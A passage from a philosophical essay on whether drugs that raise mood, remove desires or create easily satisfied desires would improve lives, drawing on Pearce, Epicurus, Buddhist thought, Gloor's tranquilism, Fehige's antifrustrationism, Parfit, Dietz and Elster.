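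Walker argues that his pill would not turn people into Huxley's Londoners. He describes a woman who had lost her husband and her job within a year. She was sad but still upbeat, and she went to the psychiatrist Richard Friedman only for advice about her grieving son. Walker also cites research in which the happiest students had the full range of good and bad moods. To critics who say that there is more to life than happiness, he replies that happy people tend to achieve more. One large review found average correlations between happiness and success of 0.27 at work, 0.27 in relationships and 0.32 in health. These correlations are modest, since a figure of 0.27 means that happiness statistically accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in success at work. But they count against the assumption that cheerful people do nothing with their lives. If Walker is right that happiness causes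 some of the success, a pill that improved people's mood would also help them function somewhat better.

### Raising the whole range of feeling

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to go much further. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He wants "gradients of bliss", in which good and bad events still feel different but even the worst moments are pleasant. He prefers this to uniform bliss because people who felt the same whatever happened would have no reason to do one thing instead of another.

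To see what this would preserve, suppose we rate a woman's feelings on a scale where zero is neutral. Today they range from −8 when a friend dies to +6 when another friend comes home after a long absence. The invented figures below compare her feelings today with how she would feel under three ways of improving them.

| Event | Today | Constant bliss | Everything raised by 15 | Differences halved, then raised by 20 |
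|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend dies | −8 | 20 | 7 | 16 |
| She misses a train | −1 | 20 | 14 | 19.5 |
| An ordinary breakfast | +1 | 20 | 16 | 20.5 |
| A friend comes home | +6 | 20 | 21 | 23 |

Constant bliss destroys the information in her feelings. Raising every feeling by 15 preserves it, even though her worst moment then feels better than her best one does today. Her attitude to risk also stays the same. Suppose she can either have an ordinary breakfast at home or set out for the station, where she is equally likely to meet her friend or miss the train. The trip has the higher average in every case: 2.5 against 1 today, 17.5 against 16 after the rise, and 21.25 against 20.5 in the last column. Any change of the form *a* + *bx*, where *x* is the old feeling and *b* is greater than zero, preserves such choices. If *b* is very small, though, she may have trouble noticing the differences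 between her feelings.

Her choices do change when one option is to feel nothing. If an hour of surgery would feel like −6, she will ask for an anaesthetic, since feeling nothing counts as zero. With her feelings raised by 15, the same surgery feels like +9, and she would rather stay awake. She can still use her feelings to decide how to spend a waking hour, but no longer to tell which experiences are worse than none.

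It is also not yet known whether a dip in pleasure would protect people as well as pain does, for example by making them pull a hand off a hot stove. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, feels almost no pain and very little anxiety. She has worked, married and raised children, which suggests that a good life needs much less suffering than most people endure. But she has sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Her pain signal is largely missing, whereas Pearce would replace pain with a dip in pleasure or an artificial sensor.

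Feelings don't seem to be purely comparative. The widow who consulted Friedman had been happy all her life without sinking back to the average, and people in chronic pain do not generally come to find it neutral. This counts against what some critics suspect, that a new range of feeling would achieve nothing because people would get used to it until a 7 felt like agony.

### Grief, guilt and love on the new scale

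When her friend dies, the woman on Pearce's scale drops from 16 to 7. She may cancel her plans, go through old photographs and talk about him for hours. She is grieving if grief consists of attention, memory and longing, but if grief has to hurt, she only looks like she is grieving. The widow Walker describes shows that buoyancy and mourning can go together, but she was sad in the ordinary sense, so her case supports Walker's milder pill better than it supports Pearce's idea of a life in which nothing ever feels bad.

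Guilt seems harder to move up the scale. Suppose the woman betrays a friend's confidence and falls to 10. She knows that she did wrong, and the drop gives her a reason to apologise. But her friend may not be satisfied, because people who have been wronged usually want the other person to be troubled by it, and the woman still feels good at 10. Her guilt could still lead her to put things right, but it would be less convincing as a sign of remorse.

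Much of love would survive the pill. A woman who took it could still delight in someone's company, look after him and prefer him to everyone else. Loving someone also means being vulnerable to what happens to him, and she would keep a weaker form of this vulnerability. His illness would still lower her mood, but she wouldn't feel bad. Whether that is enough depends on whether some events call for a feeling that is actually bad, a question that grief and guilt also raise.

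### Whether feelings ought to fit their objects

Philosophers call a feeling fitting when its object really is the way the feeling presents it, such as dangerous, funny or a terrible loss. Fear of a harmless house spider does not fit, because it presents the spider as dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned in 2000 against confusing fit with moral propriety. A cruel joke may be funny, so amusement fits it, even if it would be wrong to laugh. Fit also differs from usefulness, since grief fits a death even when it helps nobody.

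The argument against a pill that keeps everyone cheerful can then be set out in four steps:

1. The death of a close friend is a serious loss, and grief fits it.
2. Someone whose pill keeps her cheerful throughout does not grieve.
3. It is bad for a person, in itself, if her feelings do not fit the important events of her life.
4. So the pill makes her life worse in one respect, even if it is more pleasant overall.

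A hedonist will reject the third step. We can test that step by imagining two brothers who live through the same events, behave in the same way and have the same total of pleasure and pain. One is overjoyed when his daughter is born and desolate when his wife dies. The other is desolate at the birth and overjoyed at the death. The second brother's life seems to have gone badly wrong, although a hedonist would say the two lives are equally good.

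Part of this reaction may be moral, because he seems a poor husband and father. To test this without the family, suppose a man is bored by the music he has waited years to hear and thrilled by parking fines. His life still seems to be missing something, but the judgement is weaker. This suggests that how well someone's feelings fit events matters to their well-being mainly when the events involve people and projects they care about.

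A feeling can also be correct without being good for the person who has it, just as a true belief about the number of tiles on a roof does little for anyone's life. Defenders of the third step can answer that it concerns only important events, and that feelings help people notice what matters. Scientific American's *The Problem with Artificial Willpower* describes a student who lacks motivation because her subject does not interest her. A drug that made her keen would get her through the degree but might hide the fact that she had chosen the wrong one. This is a good reason to worry about constant cheerfulness, but a hedonist can accept it because it concerns the consequences of feelings that don't fit.

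The demand for fit can also be too strict. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, wrote that "an untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being". But tens of millions of people die every year, and anyone who mourned each of them properly would have no time for anything else. Walker asks how much negative emotion a good life needs, and observes that most people would not call someone like the widow who consulted Friedman shrunken. It seems more plausible that sorrow over distant deaths is fitting but not required, and that only a close loss requires it.

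Even grief for someone close fades faster than many people expect. In *Love and Death* (2007) the philosopher Dan Moller discussed evidence that most widows and widowers recover fairly quickly. If that is acceptable when it happens naturally, a pill with the same effect could hardly be a disaster. But Moller thought there was something to regret in this resilience, because people who recover so soon lose touch with how much the dead person mattered to them.

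Pearce's proposal would keep feelings in proportion to events, since a death would still feel worse than a missed train, but it fails a stricter demand that the level of each feeling also fit the event. This hardly matters for breakfast, because no fact settles whether it should feel like +1 or +16. It is harder to believe that nothing settles how a death should feel. In grief we feel the loss as bad, and it is not obvious that a pleasant feeling could do the same, however far it falls below the usual level. For most of life, then, raising the scale would do little or no harm to fit, and the relief from suffering would be enormous. The harm would come at a few moments, such as a deathbed or a betrayal, and it is reasonable to want to feel those as they are without thinking that anyone should be made to.

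## A life from which desire has been removed

Pearce would make a friend's death feel less bad. A person could also be untroubled by it if she had no desire for her friend to live. For more than two thousand years, philosophers have recommended wanting less, in milder forms than this one, which sounds monstrous. They gave this advice mostly to people who could expect hunger, illness and early bereavement. Abundance would remove some of the reasons for the advice, but a post-scarcity society might also have a drug that removed desires directly, which would make the advice much easier to follow.

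### The desires Epicurus would keep

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that the best life is the most pleasant one and the greatest pleasures come with tranquillity, which is freedom from bodily pain and mental distress. *The Pleasures of Tranquillity* (Voorhoeve, 2021) explains that Epicurus thought people worry mainly because they fear that important desires will go unmet. He therefore sorted desires by whether a person can safely have them.

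"Natural and necessary" desires are for things people need to live well, such as food, shelter, companionship and (Epicurus thought) correct philosophy. Everyone should keep these. "Natural and unnecessary" desires involve no mistake, but people can manage without satisfying them. A taste for banquets does no harm to someone who enjoys them when they come along and doesn't miss them otherwise. "Empty" desires, such as the wish for fame, depend on false beliefs about the world or about what is worth having, and people should reason themselves out of them.

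Epicurus's advice is more demanding than it sounds. Voorhoeve wants to live until all his children are in their mid-twenties, when he would be 70, and he estimates his chance of dying before then at about 17 per cent. If the risk disturbs him and he can't reduce it, Epicurus would have him replace the desire with a safer one, such as the desire that someone close to the children see them into adulthood. Epicureans must also avoid risky ambitions, or pursue them as amateurs do, without much depending on success.

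The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, said that Epicurus was describing the condition of a dead man. Voorhoeve answers that a tranquil person has plenty to enjoy. She feels secure and in control, takes some pride in having reasoned her way out of her fears, and can give her whole attention to a meal or a conversation. But these are the pleasures of someone who still has some desires and has satisfied them. Epicurus would probably also allow more desires in a post-scarcity society, because he objected to luxuries only where people couldn't count on having them. Wanting to own the longest yacht in the world would still be unsafe, since only one yacht can be the longest.

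### Why Buddhists compare desire to thirst

Buddhism traces suffering to *taṇhā*, Pali for thirst or craving. In *Better to Be a Renunciant*, Fink (2013) describes craving as a sense that something is missing, and distinguishes it from clinging, the possessive attitude people take to what they already have. Abundance would satisfy many cravings but do much less to reduce clinging, since a rich woman with a healthy son can still lie awake worrying about losing him.

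Fink argues that nobody gains by craving. Someone whose craving goes unsatisfied would have been better off without it, and someone who satisfies it only gets back to where she would have been anyway, like a smoker who lights a cigarette. One objection is that hunger makes dinner taste better. Fink answers that nobody should hit their hand with a hammer for the relief when the pain stops. Someone who waits anxiously for medical results may be delighted when they are good, but the delight is unlikely to make up for days of worry.

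He is right about the hammer, and probably about the medical results, but the dinner example is less clear. *Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) mentions people who put off eating all day to enjoy a good restaurant more. Suppose two hours of mild hunger feel like −1 each and raise the value of an hour's dinner from +3 to +6. The diner loses 2 units to hunger and gains 3 at dinner. Whether a craving is worth having depends on how unpleasant it is and how sure the person is of satisfying it, and a post-scarcity society would make satisfying it more likely.

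Fink's better argument is that people can enjoy things they never craved, such as a song that happens to come on the radio. Berridge's rats give this some support, because they still liked sugar after they had stopped looking for food. But their failure to look for food also shows the drawback of removing desire, and Fink accepts that people without any desires would never do anything. He recommends acting without attachment to the result, as someone might set out for a village without minding whether she gets there.

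### Craving, desire and preference

Gloor turns these old ideas into tranquilism, a theory of how good experiences are. On this theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a consciously felt need for something about her present experience to be different. Pleasure is useful because it removes cravings, but a moment of intense pleasure is no better than a moment of calm in which nothing bothers her.

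The theory depends on separating cravings from other kinds of wanting. Suppose a woman is on a long walk in the heat. She longs for a cold drink, which is a craving. She also wants to finish the walk because she has decided to get fitter. This is a desire, since it is conscious and moves her to act, but it comes from reflection. She would also rather her sister were healthy than ill, although she has not thought about her sister all day. That is a preference, and she will still have it when she is asleep.

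Under tranquilism, only the longing for a drink is bad. Gloor leaves open whether fulfilling the woman's goals and preferences matters in some other way. Fink's Buddhist would remove craving and clinging but let her keep the destination. Epicurus would ask whether each want rests on a mistake and whether she can rely on satisfying it. None of them recommends a life without wants, so a drug that removed every want would go well beyond their advice.

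Gloor supports his theory with the case of someone half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. She learns that if she gets up and walks through the cold for a minute, she can have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life, which she will later forget. A hedonist has to say that she would be better off going. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine for her to stay, because nothing is wrong where she is. He says the same of someone who is absorbed in a plate of potatoes and isn't comparing it with pizza, even though they would have enjoyed pizza more.

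This shows that an absent pleasure need not hurt, but it leaves open whether the pleasure would have been an improvement, which is what hedonists and tranquilists disagree about. If the value of an experience depends only on how it seems to the person at that moment, then the potatoes are perfect. But people compare moments, and someone who has had both meals may sensibly say that one was better, even though she had no complaint about the other. Gloor grants that introspection may not settle the question, and that people who seldom feel strong cravings may find his theory less attractive.

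Gloor has a firmer answer to the objection that depression refutes his view. A severely depressed person may have no motivation to change anything, which might look like freedom from craving. Gloor replies that she still urgently needs to feel different but has lost the drive or hope to do anything about it. A clinic offering to remove desire would need to check for this, because a patient who sits quietly all day could be either free from craving or severely depressed.

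### Fehige's case against extra desires

Tranquilism concerns experience, so on this view a desire does no harm if the person never feels frustrated about it. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige applied a similar idea to preferences, whether or not people feel anything when they are met. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is only as good as no preference at all, and a frustrated preference is worse than none. He calls this view antifrustrationism. In a passage that appears in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

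Fehige gives the example of a woman called Kate. Somebody paints a tree in Sydney red and then gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. Her new desire is satisfied as soon as she has it, but the painter and the pill do not seem to have done her any good. If a satisfied desire were good for a person in itself, Kate would be better off, and a society could improve everyone's life without limit by handing out such pills. Fehige therefore concludes that a satisfied desire adds nothing.

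The usual desire theory implies instead that satisfying a desire makes a person's life better. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* gives the example of a gardener who wants her tulips to survive the winter. If they do, her life goes better, and the more she wanted them to, the more she benefits. This seems right, so anyone who agrees with Fehige about Kate has to explain why the gardener's case is different.

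Antifrustrationism explains why the gardener benefits and Kate does not. The gardener already wants her tulips to live, so their survival saves her from a frustrated desire. Kate had no desire about the tree that could have been frustrated. But Kate might also gain nothing because her desire is trivial, is unconnected to anything else she cares about, and may give her no pleasure. If a pill gave her a love of music in a city full of free concerts, many people would think she had gained something. An antifrustrationist can attribute that gain to pleasure, but then the example supports his view only if pleasure accounts for all of the gain. One could also accept that Kate gains nothing and hold a reactive view, on which satisfying the desires people already have benefits them, but creating and satisfying new ones does not.

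### Three ways of counting the same desires

Three imaginary lives, in which every desire is equally strong, illustrate the disagreement. Life A has 100 desires, of which 90 are satisfied and 10 frustrated. Life B has one desire, which is satisfied. Life C has no desires.

| Measure | Life A | Life B | Life C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactions minus frustrations | 80 | 1 | 0 | A, then B, then C |
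| Share of desires satisfied | 90% | 100% | undefined (0 ÷ 0) | B above A, C unranked |
| Number of frustrations | 10 | 0 | 0 | B and C tie above A |

One way to measure how well a life goes is to subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, which fits the example of the gardener and her tulips. Antifrustrationism counts only the frustrated desires. A third measure is the share of desires that are satisfied, which people often have in mind when they say that happiness means having what you want.

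Suppose a clinic removes the desires of the woman in life A, starting with the ten frustrated ones. Her balance rises from 80 to 90, her share rises to 100 per cent, and her frustrations fall to zero. The clinic then removes 89 of her satisfied desires, which might include her love of the cello and her interest in her grandchildren. Her balance falls to 1, but her share stays at 100 per cent and her frustrations stay at zero. By either of those last two measures, she has gained from the whole treatment and lost nothing in its second stage. If the clinic removes her last desire too, her frustrations stay at zero and her share becomes undefined.

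The measures also differ on whether to take on a new desire. If the desire has a one in ten chance of frustration, it raises the expected balance by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It also raises the expected number of frustrations by 0.1, so an antifrustrationist has a small reason to avoid it and, as far as the desire itself goes, no reason to welcome it. As a society gets better at supplying what people want, the chance of frustration falls towards zero, and the reason to avoid new desires weakens with it. At zero, antifrustrationism implies that a city where everyone wants a thousand things and has them all is no better or worse than a city where nobody wants anything, so the choice between them would depend on whether removing desires is cheaper than satisfying them.

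Defenders of antifrustrationism can reasonably reply that people usually prefer to keep their desires. The woman in life A presumably wants to go on loving the cello, so a clinic that took this love away against her will would frustrate that preference. Under antifrustrationism, no number of new satisfied desires can make up for that frustration, whereas under the subtracting theory the clinic could compensate her with fifty satisfied desires about painted trees. But the reply works only while her old preference counts. If the clinic removes that preference too, we must decide whether to judge the result by what she wanted before the treatment or by what she wants now.

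### Death, an empty world and a mother who stops caring

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. The standard objection is that death deprives people of good experiences they would have had. Gloor points out that this objection works against an ordinary hedonist but not against a tranquilist, who holds that no experience is good in itself and that a moment can be no better than free of craving. On that view, being unconscious is as good as the happiest hour of one's life, so a painless death takes away no experience that would have been better than being unconscious.

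Suppose a gardener dies in her sleep a month before her pears ripen. According to tranquilism, her death is not bad for her, but according to antifrustrationism it is, because it frustrates her preferences to see the pears and to go on living. Epicurus would have advised her to make her desires conditional. She could want to eat the pears if she is alive in September, without wanting to be alive in September in order to eat them. Death can't frustrate a desire of that form. Voorhoeve accepts the consequence that, for someone who has become tranquil by reasoning, a longer life is welcome but no better than a shorter one.

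That may comfort a dying woman, but it would be an alarming principle for a hospital. If a drug had removed a patient's desires, she would have no preferences that death could frustrate. Gloor concedes that tranquilism gives counterintuitive results about killing happy people who want to live. He replies that tranquilism assesses experiences and is only one part of morality, so a person's goals can still make it wrong to kill her. This reply explains why it could be wrong to kill the gardener, but it doesn't obviously apply to someone who no longer has any goals. Her defenders would have to appeal to rights or to what she wanted earlier.

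The same reasoning favours an empty world when applied to whole populations. Suppose ten billion people each have a thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated one. Antifrustrationism ranks a world that never had anyone in it above theirs, because it has no frustrated desires and theirs has ten billion. Gloor says that in one sense, with respect to well-being, an empty world is better than one with many happy beings and a few who suffer.

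Defenders reply that emptying the actual world would frustrate billions of preferences, because most people alive now want to go on living and want humanity to have a future. If a world had never been inhabited, they say, nobody would be there to miss anything. The philosopher Johann Frick, quoted in *against conditional beneficence*, holds that we can have reason, for a person's sake, not to create her if she would be miserable, but that there is no objection on her behalf to not creating her if she would have been happy. Gloor adds that every theory of population ethics has some conclusions that most people find hard to accept.

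The last point is true, but it supports his rivals equally. Gloor can also soften the conclusion by appealing to values other than well-being, but Fehige has less room to do this. In the preface to *Preferences*, the volume that contains his paper, Fehige and Wessels (1998) say they share the belief that morality is in essence all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences. Someone who believes this and counts only frustrations has to say that a flawless post-scarcity society would be at best as good as a lifeless planet. That seems a strong reason to doubt that only frustrations count.

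We can also test the theories with a case that involves no deaths. A woman badly misses her grown-up son, who has moved abroad and seldom calls. She takes a pill that makes her indifferent to him. The pill removes both her craving and her frustrated desire, so tranquilism and antifrustrationism both imply that her well-being has improved. Her son may be hurt, which is a moral reason against the pill, but suppose he has taken one too.

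Epicureans would not necessarily recommend it. According to Voorhoeve, Epicurus seems to have advised against having children, but his followers accepted that people who do have families will care about them and can't easily stop, so the sensible course was to make the family as secure as possible. Epicurus arranged in his will for the care of his friend Metrodorus's children. An antifrustrationist can add that the mother probably wants to go on loving her son, however much it hurts, and Gloor can say that her goals matter as well as her cravings.

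These replies all rely on something the mother already cares about. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a man named Arneson who loves his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill that erased those attachments and replaced them with nothing would relieve no distress, since his life would be happy and fulfilling without it. An antifrustrationist could oppose the pill because Arneson would object to it beforehand. But a woman might take the pill before her child is born, with no wish either way about loving the child, and never come to love it. Even if machines and other people look after the child very well, she seems to have missed something good. Some of this reaction is probably moral disapproval of a cold parent, but it is hard to believe that all of it is, since people also feel sorry for her.

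### The monk and the patient

According to tranquilism, a moment without craving would be equally good for a Buddhist monk who had spent thirty years learning to let go of craving and a patient who had lost hers in an afternoon. Gloor even uses the contentment that sleeping pills produce as an example of a state without craving.

Fink would deny that the monk and the patient have reached the same state. He compares happiness with depression, which includes gloomy beliefs and a loss of motivation as well as a bad feeling. The happiness that Buddhists aim at likewise involves more than tranquillity. The monk understands that everything he loves is impermanent, and he has become kinder and more willing to relieve other people's suffering. A drug that took away the patient's desires might leave her calm but without the monk's understanding. If it took away every desire, she could not be compassionate,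 because compassion includes wanting other people to suffer less.

This also helps answer an objection from the philosopher David Benatar. He argues that if happiness consisted in having no frustrated desires, we could turn a terrible life into a splendid one by removing the desires, which is hard to believe. Fink replies that such a person might become happier without having a good life. He imagines a man named Fred, who never leaves home, sees nobody and plays solitaire all day. Fred may be perfectly content, but people would pity him, much as some readers pity Joan on her balcony.

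If the drug also gave the patient the monk's understanding and kindness, as well as his calm, the two would differ only in how they got there. Voorhoeve gives a reason to think this difference matters. On his reading of Epicurus, someone who is at peace only because he believes, without good grounds, that the gods love him has a good life, but an excellent life requires reaching that peace by reasoning. The monk has an achievement that the patient lacks. Achievement may well be good for people, but this advantage seems modest. Few people would think a smoker much worse off for losing her craving through a pill rather than willpower.

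The difference in method matters more when the treatment is likely to go wrong. The monk gives up his desires gradually, and at each stage he has enough left to judge whether the change is an improvement. If he notices that he is growing cold towards his friends, he can be troubled by it and go home. The patient makes a single decision, based on desires that the pill then removes. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while leading it, not by how she would have felt about it had she never led it. That principle works for the monk, who can say that he is glad. But a patient with no desires at all has no attitude for or against her life, and if the clinic offered her the antidote, she would not want to take it or to refuse it.

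## Making people want what they already have

A clinic could spare its patient that indifference by giving her new desires that it could always satisfy. Suppose she now longs each morning for an hour in the chair by the window, and always gets it. She wants something and is glad to have it, and if a good life consists in satisfied desires, hers is going well. A whole society could do the same for its members, perhaps with far fewer resources than it would need to build what they used to want.

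### A drug that creates the demand for itself

Derek Parfit tested this idea with an imaginary drug in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). He injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you waited more than an hour, but he gives you ample supplies, so you never have to wait. You spend the rest of each day as you do now.

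Parfit is arguing against any theory that adds up satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts frustrated ones. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Such a theory implies that you gain 8 units a day, or 2,920 a year. Parfit finds it implausible that making you an addict has done you any good, and he thinks people who aren't hedonists will agree.

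One proposal is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit points out that somebody in agony would prefer not to have the desire for the pain to stop, so the proposal implies that her agony is not bad for her. He would rather count only "global" desires, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. If you would rather not live as an addict, then on this view living as one would be bad for you, however much you want the injection each morning.

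Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the case is possible. He finds it hard to imagine someone who wants something intensely, still wants it while she knows she is getting it, and feels no pleasure. If she does feel some pleasure, the drug starts to seem like a morning coffee that a friend taught her to love. Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" misleads readers because this addiction, unlike real ones, does no harm.

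Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking can occur separately suggests that the case is less far-fetched than Heathwood supposes. But Heathwood gives another reply in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), where he distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to pursue it. In an example he takes from Warren Quinn, a man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, but Quinn thinks this disposition gives him no reason to do so. Heathwood counts only genuine attractions as relevant to well-being. If the addict's morning desire is only a disposition to inject the drug, satisfying it does her no good, and if it is a genuine attraction, the injection is probably pleasant.

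This is a good defence of desire-satisfaction theory against Parfit's drug, but a weak one against a drug that creates genuine attractions. A society that could install desires could install these too, and people would enjoy satisfying them.

### Rawls's charge and Barry's answer

John Rawls made the complaint more general in 1982. He called people who accept a desire-based theory "bare persons" and argued that they must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and even to abandon their loyalties, whenever this promises more satisfaction overall (quoted in Dietz, 2023, *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*).

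Heathwood describes a case that shows how much people might have to give up. A billionaire offers you a "Brand-New Life" in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with a career that bores you and friends you don't want to meet. You may never see your family or present friends again. However, a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing what you left. Far more of your desires will be satisfied than if you stayed. Heathwood believes you would be better off accepting. He would refuse the offer himself, and he doesn't think refusing is irrational, though he leaves open what makes it rational.

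The political philosopher Brian Barry answered Rawls in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989). Rawls had assumed that a person should have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry thought it more plausible that what matters is satisfying the wants a person actually has. He suggested the slogan "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires."

Dietz calls these two positions proactive and reactive. On the proactive view, a person benefits from gaining a new desire that is satisfied. On the reactive view, she benefits only from getting something she already wants, so the Brand-New Life takes away most of what she cares about without compensating her. Dietz observes that the proactive view partly resembles objective-list theory, because it treats gaining satisfied desires as good for a person whether or not she wants to gain them.

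### Whether a new satisfied desire is a gain

People who introduce a friend to a hobby that she comes to love usually think they have done her a favour. The proactive view explains this easily. A defender of the reactive view can say that the friend already wanted something to do on Saturdays, so the hobby satisfied an old desire, but this explanation doesn't work for someone who has no unmet desires. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) imagines a depressed woman called Anna whose only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, which she does. If new satisfied desires never benefit people, it is hard to see how recovering her interest in the world could make Anna better off.

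The reactive view has similar trouble explaining why death is bad. Dietz mentions a newborn baby, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, none of whom has strong desires about the distant future. If they die, they seem to lose a great deal, including many things they would have come to want. But on the reactive view, only what they already want counts, which in the baby's case is very little. Also, giving someone a desire that is bound to be frustrated seems to harm her, so one might expect that giving her a desire that is bound to be satisfied would benefit her.

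The best-known cases on the other side are Parfit's drug and Fehige's pill, which makes Kate want a red tree. Dietz adds a more abstract consideration, based on what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so it would be odd to change the world to make a belief true. The world is supposed to fit desires, however, so someone who gets what she wants by changing what she wants may seem to be cheating, like an archer who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the arrow.

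The archer has cheated because hitting a target is meant to show skill, but a satisfied desire need not show anything. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy people by changing their preferences rather than the facts. The argument from direction of fit therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of such changes, but it can't rule them all out.

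The philosopher Connie Rosati has a more persuasive objection. She holds that what is good for a person must suit her. Hypnosis or indoctrination might make a woman care about things that could be as alien to her as those she is incapable of caring about. They would not suit her, Rosati writes, because "she has been made to fit them." This seems right about the Brand-New Life, but it applies much less to the hobby. A friend usually suggests pottery because of what the other person is like, and she can give it up if it doesn't suit her.

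### The hypnotist and the book

Dietz argues that nobody has stated the reactive view precisely without running into serious problems, though it may sound like common sense. Suppose someone hypnotises a woman into wanting to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, it seems that getting the book would now benefit her. Dietz calls this principle Post-Acquisition Benefit. Now suppose a bystander learns of the plan a week earlier and cannot stop it, but orders the book so that it arrives when she wants it. He also seems to benefit her, although she doesn't want the book when he orders it. Dietz calls this Bystander Benefit.

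Both principles imply that satisfying a desire somebody has created can be good for her. The reactive view says that creating the desire and then satisfying it does not benefit her. The table shows how hard it is to accept both ideas. It counts her life without the hypnosis as zero and gives the new desire a strength of 1.

| How the new desire counts | No hypnosis | Hypnosis and the book | Hypnosis but no book |
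|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction adds 1, frustration subtracts 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Only frustration counts | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The implanted desire doesn't count | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the book benefits her after the hypnosis, the value in the third column must be higher than the value in the fourth. If the hypnotist did not make her better off, the value in the third column must be no higher than the value in the second. Only the middle row, antifrustrationism, meets both conditions. It implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having existed.

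*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) explains why it is a mistake to ignore desires that have the wrong kind of cause, as the bottom row does. Heathwood imagines watching late-night advertisements until he wants nothing more than a vacuum-powered haircutting machine. On his theory, a thing benefits him only if he still wants it while he has it, so the machine does him no good if his desire fades when it arrives, as often happens. But if he is pleased with the machine and goes on wanting it, he is better off for having it, however manipulative the advertising was.

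Dietz considers ignoring all future desires instead, but this would mean that saving for retirement doesn't benefit a young man who doesn't yet care about being old. His most promising proposal makes well-being depend on who is judging it. Someone whose present choice decides whether a desire will exist can't count that desire, but everybody else can. The hypnotist therefore can't claim in advance that he will benefit the woman by making her want the book and then supplying it, but the bystander can claim to benefit her by ordering it.

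Dietz admits that the proposal has strange results. Once the hypnosis is over, the hypnotist can correctly say that it benefited the woman. And if she cannot prevent it, she too must regard the coming hypnosis as good for her, while the hypnotist must not. These results are a serious problem for the proposal, because the reactive view was attractive largely for respecting the person's own point of view.

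One could also keep the simple adding theory and look more closely at what people want. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has only the final tests left. She could instead take a pill that replaces this ambition with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. The theory seems to imply that she has no self-interested reason to prefer either option. Yu replies that Faith probably has other desires that readers overlook, such as a desire to keep the ambition that makes her who she is.

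If the ambition has a strength of 5 and the hidden desire a strength of 3, becoming an astronaut gives her 5 + 3 = 8, while the pill gives her 5 − 3 = 2. If the pill also gave her a desire of strength 3 to have lost her old ambition, it would still score only 5. If that extra desire had a strength of 6, the two options would tie at 8. Yu accepts this as a small drawback. It would be a larger drawback in a society that could make desires as strong as it liked, because at a strength of 7 the pill becomes the better option under the theory. Yu's appeal to hidden desires explains why most actual people should refuse such offers, but a generous enough offer would still turn Faith into one of Rawls's bare persons.

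### Desires that nothing could frustrate

If gaining satisfied desires is good for people, it matters how easily they could gain them. Hemmerich points out that some desires are already satisfied when they form. He imagines Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70. She feels no gratitude or gladness about it. She then forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. The adding theory implies that her life gets better each time.

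Measuring the proportion of satisfied desires doesn't help. A woman who has satisfied 6 of 10 equally strong desires scores 60 per cent. If a pill makes her also want 90 correct sums, such as 396 + 575 = 971, to be correct, her score rises to 96 per cent, even though her four unsatisfied desires might be for a home, a friend, a job and good health.

Heathwood could reply that nobody is genuinely attracted to a sum. But Hemmerich remembers learning as a schoolboy about Euler's identity, an equation that links several of the most important numbers in mathematics. He thought it so beautiful that he wanted it to be true, and he still wants this now that he knows the proof. Excluding all desires that are already satisfied when they form would also be awkward. Someone who forms a desire to live past 50 one second before her fiftieth birthday would then benefit, but someone who forms it one second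 later would not.

Counting desires seems to be the wrong way to measure what people gain from them. The friend who takes up pottery gains enjoyment, something to get better at and perhaps some company. Anna would gain similar things if she recovered, but Gertrude and the woman with the ninety sums gain none of them. A defender of the proactive view might protest, correctly, that this explanation brings in goods other than satisfaction. It also gives no objection to the Brand-New Life, because the billionaire's pill would supply plenty of enjoyment and company.

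### Sour grapes

People's desires often shrink to fit their circumstances without anyone giving them a pill. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster wrote the classic account of such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable that gave the book its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. His mind changes without his noticing, which spares him the frustration of wanting what he can't have. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as Epicurus advised.

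Elster also thought that preferences like the fox's tend to reverse when the constraint disappears. If someone lowers the branch and the fox eats the grapes, his contempt for them was probably an adaptation to being unable to reach them. If a man moved to the country because he couldn't afford the city, and now turns down a free flat in the city, he has more likely learned that he prefers the country.

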